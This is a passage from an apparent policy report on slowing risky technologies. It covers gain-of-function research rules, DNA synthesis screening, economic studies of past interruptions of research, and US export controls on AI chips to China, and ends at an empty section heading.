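In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had received its licence and, in the court's view, had nothing left to gain from the case. The judges did not say whether a scientist needs a licence to publish such a paper. To get an answer, a researcher would probably have to challenge a refusal or publish without permission and risk prosecution, and few have much reason to try. When the European Union rewrote its export rules in 2021, it kept both exemptions.

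The Dutch government, unlike the American board, had the legal power to block the paper, but it granted a licence. This added little delay, because American officials had accepted the board's new advice only a week before. A refusal would have been a stronger test of that power, although it could not have recalled the copies already abroad.

### The American funding pause of 2014

Several accidents in the summer of 2014 turned attention from publication to the experiments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that its staff had mishandled live anthrax and had shipped an influenza sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus.

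On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause covered studies that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the respiratory route. (SARS and MERS are severe diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It did not cover most tests on natural strains. Officials asked researchers who already had funding, from any source, to pause such work voluntarily while experts reviewed the risks.

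An agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. MERS researchers argued that the pause was blocking their search for laboratory animals in which to test drugs and vaccines. The NIH had halted 21 projects but eventually let ten continue, five on MERS and five on influenza. For most of its three years, the pause held back only about a dozen NIH projects.

The pause affected research outside the United States, because Fouchier's laboratory depended partly on NIH money. But it could not restrict foreign scientists who had other funders. The Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China had published comparable influenza experiments in *Science* in May 2013, so China had the skill to continue such work without American help.

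The best-documented case from the pause itself concerns coronaviruses. In 2017 the Wuhan Institute of Virology published a study in which its scientists had built hybrid bat coronaviruses. Chinese agencies paid for part of the work, and the NIH paid for part through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York. In 2016 NIH officials had asked whether the pause applied to this work and decided it did not, because they did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that one hybrid had made laboratory mice sicker than the original virus did, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge.

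So research close to the kind the pause covered continued in China, with some American money. Some critics allege that the pause drove it there, though this grant, at least, began in June 2014, four months before the pause. People still disagree about whether the experiments met the definition of gain-of-function research and whether a laboratory accident in Wuhan started the COVID-19 pandemic. The NIH says that the viruses in the work it funded were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it.

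The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to require a review before it funded such experiments. Within about a year, reviewers had approved new influenza projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, the two at the centre of the dispute. Both had lost around four years on this line of work by then. The pause had given the government time to write the review procedure.

### The 2025 order and the policy that followed

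On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that went further, ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considers inadequate. The order also suspended federally funded research of this kind elsewhere. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a first notice to scientists two days later and another that June on ending or suspending projects.

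The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, so American policy now includes part of what biologists asked for in 2024.

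An independent panel must review borderline work, and a plan for keeping it within permitted limits, before it can be funded. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the rules, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of those who say no. If an experiment unexpectedly exceeds those limits, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, and one person's violation may count against the whole institution.

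Privately funded research remains legal. The policy states that a complete ban would need a new law, and it assigns a group of officials to explore further measures for private work. But a university that takes federal money for life sciences must report to the government any dangerous gain-of-function research that others fund.

The policy is far less strict about information. It does not ban purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. Journals "should consider" setting up their own reviews. After 2012, officials put the compulsory rules at the start of a project, before there are any results to leak.

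Opponents think the rules will also stop useful work. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safer laboratories instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. (CIDRAP is a research centre directed by Osterholm, who dissented in 2012.) The policy allows scientists to develop vaccines and other medical products, but they may not know in advance which experiments will lead to one.

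The policy required each funding agency to issue guidance on the details by mid-November 2026. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review committees. The suspension of May 2025 stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place, so borderline projects have been waiting much longer than planned.

### Licensing laboratories and screening DNA orders

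The H5N1 papers have been public since 2012, and nobody can withdraw them. Someone who wanted to misuse them would still need a virus or the genetic material to make one, a suitable laboratory and considerable tacit knowledge. Governments can restrict some of these.

The United States already licenses possession of the most dangerous germs. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it may hold a listed pathogen or toxin, regardless of who funds its work, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. This protects mainly against outsiders, but the FBI concluded that an insider, Bruce Ivins, was responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. He was a government scientist who had worked on anthrax for decades.

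In August 2026 the NIH proposed a biosafety policy that would replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar and extend supervision to all biohazards, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). Each institution would give a written assurance that it follows the rules, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new requirements (2026). The NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. The assurance would resemble a licence, but only institutions that take NIH money would need one.

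Another physical control is the screening of DNA orders. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check the customer and the requested sequence before shipping. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies began to screen orders voluntarily in the following years. In April 2024 the White House made federal research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen orders, and a year later Trump's order required officials to revise or replace those rules (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

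The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work. Scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that a federal standards agency has tested. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that the screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

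Screening avoids several of the problems that defeated redaction. A supplier does not have to keep a paper secret or decide who may read it. It can stop an order years after publication, and it gets another chance with each new order. Legitimate scientists can still discuss their work with foreigners. But the supplier has to recognise a dangerous sequence, which gets harder as people learn to design new ones.

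The rules still have large gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives the views of three American specialists who broadly welcome screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says the rules bind only federally funded researchers and that a determined buyer might get round the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back benchtop machines already in use but does not require it. She adds that scientists can alter germs without ordering DNA made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the standards agency will have enough money for the job.

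Suppliers have asked for stricter rules, partly because careful companies bear costs that careless rivals avoid. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for a law on screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would also cover private customers.

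An American law would not bind a foreign company that sells only to foreign customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that access to the American market could persuade many foreign suppliers to screen anyway, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies that would leave a would-be attacker unsure which of the remaining suppliers might let an order through.

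## Three interruptions of research whose effects were measured

Nobody knows how much virology research the 2014 US funding pause prevented, because nobody can observe what the laboratories would have done without it. Historians of fission and cryptography face the same problem. For three other interruptions, economists have tried to solve it with difference-in-differences. They compare changes among scientists or inventions that an interruption affected heavily with changes among similar ones that it affected little. The difference between these changes is the effect of the interruption if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so the reliability of each estimate depends on its comparison group.

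### The boycott of German science

When war broke out in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with colleagues in the Central Powers. The most important of these was Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German scientists because many had publicly defended their army's conduct in Belgium, keeping them out of international associations and most conferences. The boycott gradually weakened and officially ended in June 1926.

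Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, first checked how much the First World War had reduced the flow of scientific knowledge. Harvard librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached them about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The delay for *Nature*, which came from Britain, rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

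In some 35,000 papers, the share of references to recent work from the enemy camp also fell, by 22 percentage points relative to the share of references to work from the author's own country. Iaria and colleagues call this a decline of about 85 per cent, but that figure reflects the change in the gap between the two shares, not the proportion of enemy references that disappeared. If an American chemist with ten references replaces a German one with an American one, the German share falls by ten points and the American share rises by ten, so the gap changes by twenty. On the same measure, references to the very best enemy research fell by 131 per cent, although a simple count cannot fall by more than 100 per cent.

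Scientists kept citing enemy papers published before the war, so it is more likely that they didn't know about the wartime papers than that they refused to cite them. Some knowledge still spread through neutral countries, whose scientists went on citing both sides. In 1916 the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter passed Einstein's work on general relativity to Arthur Eddington in Cambridge, who helped to test it during the solar eclipse of 1919.

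Iaria and colleagues tested whether the break harmed research by comparing scientists who had depended on enemy work to different degrees. They measured this dependence with prewar references, calculating how often scientists in each field and country had cited leading research from home, from friendly countries and from the enemy camp. In their main test, a paper counted as leading if it later ranked in the top 1 per cent of its field by citations over almost a century. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany, and 32 per cent of their references to leading research went to the enemy camp, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. If contact mattered, the biochemists' research should have suffered more after 1914, although both groups were in the same country during the same war.

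The study followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. It estimates that after 1914, scientists as dependent as the American biochemists each published about 0.15 fewer papers a year than if they had been as independent as the biologists, a fall of about a third. Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent, published 55 per cent less than a group that relied only on leading research from home.

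The loss for a typical scientist was about the same whether measured by access to the top 1 per cent of research or the top 3 per cent. Iaria and colleagues stress that losing access to the top 1 per cent did about twice as much damage, which is true for an equal share of references, but scientists cited top 3 per cent work about twice as often.

Research quality also seems to have suffered. Before the war, a scientist in a heavily dependent field had about a one in 1,000 chance each year of publishing work that led to a Nobel nomination. The estimated effect of the break was large enough to eliminate that chance, although the estimate is based on only 234 nominees. Dependent scientists also introduced fewer new technical terms, and fewer of their terms later appeared in American patents. Scientists of above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest.

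The war also took away students, money and time, but this general disruption is unlikely to explain the whole result. The study compares scientists within the same camp, field and year, allows for combat and deaths in each country, and repeats the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. Obituaries show that dependent scientists did not die at unusual rates. The gap also appears within the United States, where there was no fighting.

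The loss is harder to attribute specifically to the break with the enemy. Scientists who had depended on friendly countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much, and on the main measure the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. The dependent fields had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. This may reflect lasting damage, but these fields had been gaining on the others before 1914, and some of that growth might have slowed even in peacetime.

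### Eleven thousand secret patent applications

A law of July 1940 allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. The office stopped work on those applications, and inventors could not appeal. It used a successor to this law against George Davida in the 1970s. During the Second World War, the office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, about one for every 25 applications, on inventions such as radar, synthetic rubber and cipher machines. On 30 November 1945 it lifted almost all the remaining orders, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

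Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, uses that mass release to compare inventions kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He measures each against ordinary patents of the same technical class and year. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would mislead, because officials had picked out important inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents. As a further check, Gross looks at inventions that officials considered for secrecy but left open. He excludes Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret much longer.

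Across all the patents, longer secrecy had no clear effect on whether later patents cited an invention. An effect appears only among patents whose owners had no contract from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. In that group, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the trend among ordinary patents. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may be why their patents show no similar loss of citations.

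The difference appears mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original, then fades. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention for a few years but not to have suppressed the ideas permanently. Patents did not have to list citations until 1947, so Gross repeated the test with new technical words in patent titles and got a similar result.

Secrecy also kept some inventions off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence comes from only one company, and a competitor may have sold something that did the same job.

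Firms whose patent applications were made secret often left the field. Gross compares how likely these firms were to file any patent in a technical area before and after the war, depending on the share of their wartime applications in that area placed under secrecy orders. The table shows the change in that likelihood from the 1930–34 baseline, in percentage points, for every ten-point rise in that share.

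| Firms and other patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2.7 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Without a government research contract | −4.0 | −3.8 | −2.6 |
| With a government research contract | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Small (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | −6.7 | −6.5 | −4.0 |
| Large | −2.2 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The figures for contractors and large owners are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Small owners fared worst, but part of their decline may have started earlier. They were already down 2.7 points on the same measure in 1935–39, before any secrecy orders, although that figure is also imprecise.

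A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing but keeping its inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks that firms did cut or redirect their research, because small firms reacted more, even though large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. The end of the war is another possible explanation. Firms with many secrecy orders made things that armies wanted, and some may have left those fields in 1945 because armies stopped buying. The loss of government sales might matter even for firms that had never held a research contract.

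Secrecy orders could also cause a firm to lose patent rights abroad. National Cash Register risked losing its rights in Britain unless it pursued an application there, which the American order forbade.

To test whether secrecy kept ideas from spreading, Gross traced 1,143 new word stems from wartime patent titles through the full text of other patents and through the books that Google has scanned. Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents followed the same trend as the use of words from open ones. It then jumped as officials lifted the secrecy orders. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but word counts in published texts can't show what enemies and allies learned by other means. Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a complete proximity fuse in 1944, and German engineers learned about the newest Allied radar from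 a set recovered from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam.

The study also does not establish how much, if at all, secrecy orders damaged American invention as a whole. Any damage may have been small, because the technical classes with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

### The stem cell funding limit of 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists had first isolated them in 1998. Obtaining the cells destroys an early embryo, and Bush opposed that destruction on moral grounds. Federal grants could pay only for work on existing cell lines, which are self-renewing cultures. Scientists could still create and study new lines with non-federal money.

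Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used a government report to identify the main stem cell papers published before the decision, then collected every later paper that cited them to see who was building on the work. For comparison, they did the same with landmark papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that biologists had discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not apply to. Both fields were new and fashionable, and both were exposed to the effects of the September 2001 attacks and the general growth of science abroad. If American work fell behind foreign work only in stem cells, the policy was the likely cause.

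Furman and colleagues estimate that American output in the field was 35 to 40 per cent lower than they would have expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American work recovered relative to foreign work between 2004 and 2007. Earlier studies had also found the initial decline but had not documented the recovery.

Scientists at elite American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered less fully. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners were affected less than papers by Americans alone. Furman and colleagues conclude from these patterns and from interviews that leading universities found other money, and that some scientists continued their research by working with colleagues in countries with looser rules.

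Private donors could move quickly. In March 2004 Douglas Melton of Harvard announced 17 new cell lines, created without federal money, and offered them to other researchers. Laboratories with both private and federal funding had to keep the equipment and accounts for each separate, which was easier for a rich university. In November 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion of state money on stem cell research over about ten years, but lawsuits delayed the main bond sales until 2007. California's money therefore cannot explain why the recovery began in 2004, though it may have helped to sustain it.

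The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the limit had increased worldwide funding for the field by prompting state governments, industry and philanthropists to contribute. That does not fit the first two years, when American scientists fell well short, but it could be true of the later ones. The estimates do not separate state money from private money or show how much research each paid for.

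The 2001 decision allowed the first federal grants for this research, as Furman and colleagues point out in an earlier draft, so it is misleading to call the policy a cut. They measure the shortfall against an estimate of what American scientists would have done under a more generous policy, using RNA interference research as the benchmark. American scientists may have had a special advantage in that field, since two Americans won the 2006 Nobel Prize for discovering RNA interference. If so, the estimate makes their stem cell research look further behind than it was. The comparison with foreign scientists has a similar problem. If other governments spent more on stem cells because they saw an opening, American work would look worse even if the world as a whole lost little.

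### American and Chinese science since 2018

A newer interruption is still in progress between the United States and China, the world's two largest producers of research. In 2018 the NIH began to investigate American scientists suspected of hiding foreign ties. That November the Justice Department started its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics. The department ended the initiative in 2022.

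*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 113,000 scientists in the United States. After the NIH investigations began, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with partners in other countries. The drop was larger when the study accounted for how often the papers were cited. As in the boycott of German science, losing partners hurt scientists on the restricting side, although fear of investigation probably caused some of the harm.

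Studies disagree about how much research in China suffered. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, found that the China Initiative lowered the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. The most productive researchers suffered most, as they had after 1914. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covered scientists in China more broadly and found that they cited American research less but were no less productive on average. It also found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6 per cent less productive. The two findings about China are compatible if a small group with close American ties lost a good deal while most of their colleagues were barely affected.

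Flynn and colleagues also found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States and more likely to go to another English-speaking country. These students stayed in science but took their skills to universities outside the United States.

Scientists in the two countries are only partly cut off from each other. They can still read most of each other's papers the day they appear, whereas Harvard's chemists in 1917 had to wait more than a year. The pandemic also cut travel and changed research priorities from 2020, which makes the later years hard to interpret.

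### From lost papers to lost time

A government that wants to slow a technology needs to know how long the delay would be, which counts of papers and patents do not directly measure. The delay can be roughly estimated in the stem cell case. If American output ran 35 to 40 per cent below its expected level from August 2001 to the end of 2003 and then returned to that level, American laboratories would have lost between ten months and a year of work at the expected pace. The worldwide delay was probably shorter, because foreign laboratories carried on and American scientists could build on their findings.

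The effect of the stem cell limit faded because scientists could get around the limit by changing funders or partners. Wartime inventors could not avoid a secrecy order this way, because it applied no matter who paid for the work. But the orders restricted only what inventors could disclose and sell. The army could still use the inventions, and their owners could keep improving them. Secrecy orders are therefore a poor way to slow a technology that the government issuing them wants to build.

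In all three cases, much of the harm fell on the side that imposed the restriction. The patent orders and the funding limit hurt American firms and universities. Allied scientists imposed the boycott, and their references to enemy research fell somewhat more than those of the scientists they boycotted. We can't judge from these estimates whether the restrictions were worthwhile, because nobody has measured their benefits. Gross can show how much secrecy hurt American firms, but not how much longer the war would have lasted if Germany and Japan had read those firms' patents.

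A deliberate global halt would differ from all three interruptions. Both camps continued their research after 1914, and stem cell scientists who wanted to continue could find a country that allowed the work or a donor who would fund it. A halt that removed those options might slow a field far more than the American limit did. But it would have to restrain people who already had the knowledge and wanted to use it, while these studies mostly cover people who wanted to work but lacked the knowledge or the money. The studies don't estimate how many people would comply, how many would continue in secret, or how quickly those who complied would catch up afterwards. Recovery times varied. American stem cell research was back on course within about six years, while the fields that had relied on enemy science in 1914 were still behind sixteen years later.

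## AI chips: controls on a physical product

Governments that want to slow AI, or just a rival's AI, have concentrated on chips because training an advanced model takes thousands of them and only a few firms in the world can make them. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium in much the same way. A company that can't get these chips will find it harder to replace them than American stem cell scientists found it to get around the 2001 funding limit, which they did by finding other money and partners.

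### Why chips look controllable

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Analysts often measure compute in units of the H100, a GPU that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs.

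An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, so 20,000 of them can draw 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. A building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory chips that come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few governments acting together could therefore follow almost every new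 AI chip from the factory to its first buyer. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt advanced AI development, thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

### From the 2022 rule to the H200 licences

The United States began to use this chokepoint against China on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security required licences to send China the most powerful AI chips or equipment for making advanced chips. American citizens and permanent residents also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips, so the rule covered some know-how as well as goods.

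The 2022 limits covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculating power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data exchange speed and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated far more slowly but had plenty of fast memory. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

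The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, a near-total bar on China and limits on what most other countries could import. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

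President Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, after China had imported almost $18 billion worth. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. On 8 December, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received a 25 per cent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, and a seller could ship China at most half as much as it shipped to American customers. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

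By January 2026, Washington had narrowed its goal from keeping all powerful AI chips out of China to keeping out only the newest ones. This policy makes sense as a way to preserve a US lead, but very little sense as a way to prevent China from developing a particular AI capability at all.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use the newest chips by renting them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the world's largest importers of American AI chips. Data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. In 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for chips going to Chinese companies' operations outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. But the guidance did not require data centres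 to stop using chips they already had.

An interim final rule released in mid-November 2026 went much further. It took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

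The main control is based on total processing performance (TPP). The bureau calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of trillions of operations it can do in a second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. It takes 758 H100s, or four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 servers, to exceed the limit. Because the limit is set in computing power rather than number of chips, faster chips do not weaken it.

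A data centre operator can't stay under the limit by spreading the work over several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough for sites to count as linked.

Before selling chips to a data centre, exporters have to find out how it checks its own customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre refuses to say, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before selling.

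The duty continues after delivery. An operator that bought chips for permitted customers and later rents capacity above the limit to Chinese customers needs permission for the change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

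The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any user in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials see a higher risk there that someone will divert the chips elsewhere. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

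The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The replacement is stricter in one respect. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit on rented capacity.

### When a control on goods becomes a control on a service

Unlike a machine tool, which has to be loaded with metal, a chip can be used from another country. A developer in Hangzhou can send data over the internet to a chip in Malaysia and read the results without the chip ever entering China. Until recently, American law did little to restrict this. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the seller sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

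In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal power to reverse this everywhere. The bureau had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The bureau nevertheless maintains that renting more than half of a data centre's compute to a Chinese company has required a licence since 2023, and says that firms that broke this requirement should report themselves. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review find it rather comic to claim that a prohibition existed for three years without anyone noticing, but their clients could face penalties.

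Enforcing the new rule will also require different checks. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips by opening the crate, but inspectors can't tell who is using a data centre by walking through it. The bureau has to rely on contracts, ownership records and what operators say about their customers, some of whom may be intermediaries with customers of their own. The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never left the country, so it doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting computing power there.

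Renting out chips has one advantage for a government over selling them, which is that the owner can cut off a renter's access but cannot take back a chip sold to a buyer in Shanghai. If the United States could reliably see who was renting, it might prefer that Chinese companies rent chips rather than buy them. However, customers would still keep any models they had trained on the chips after the rental ended.

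### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the AI compute in the country, but only about 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate's 90 per cent confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the quantities alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for claims that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected cases. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each seemed to sell. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

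Both methods depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and journalists have found somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent of the chips that left legitimate channels. Two unproven cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one concerning Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents builds on the same earlier study that Epoch AI used to count dealers, so it is not fully independent evidence. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

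The Megaspeed case shows that chips can be hard to count even though they are physical objects. According to Bloomberg reporting used by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from its founding in 2023 to late 2025, but Nvidia's records showed only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 as possible diversion, and its model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

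American officials opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint government statement summarised in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The Justice Department later took over the case from Commerce and is pursuing it as a criminal matter. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says that inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian authorities found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. Serving Chinese customers from Southeast Asia was not in itself illegal, so investigators would have to show that chips left the data centres or that the company broke another rule.

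In late 2026 the US restricted China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres (Stan, 2026). Lawyers had been expecting a rule of this kind for some time.

A much smaller case has better evidence. Bloomberg traced 22 servers containing H800 chips from Dell to Aperia, a Singapore company, and then to a facility in Shanghai. Serial numbers made it possible to follow individual machines, and Bloomberg checked them with someone familiar with the sale. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* says it is still unclear how the servers got to China.

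Prosecutions have tended to come late. The Justice Department's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* describes a Florida case in which the alleged scheme ran from September 2023 to November 2025. AI changes a lot in two years, and by then the buyers would already have had most of the benefit.

### The engineers who left ASML

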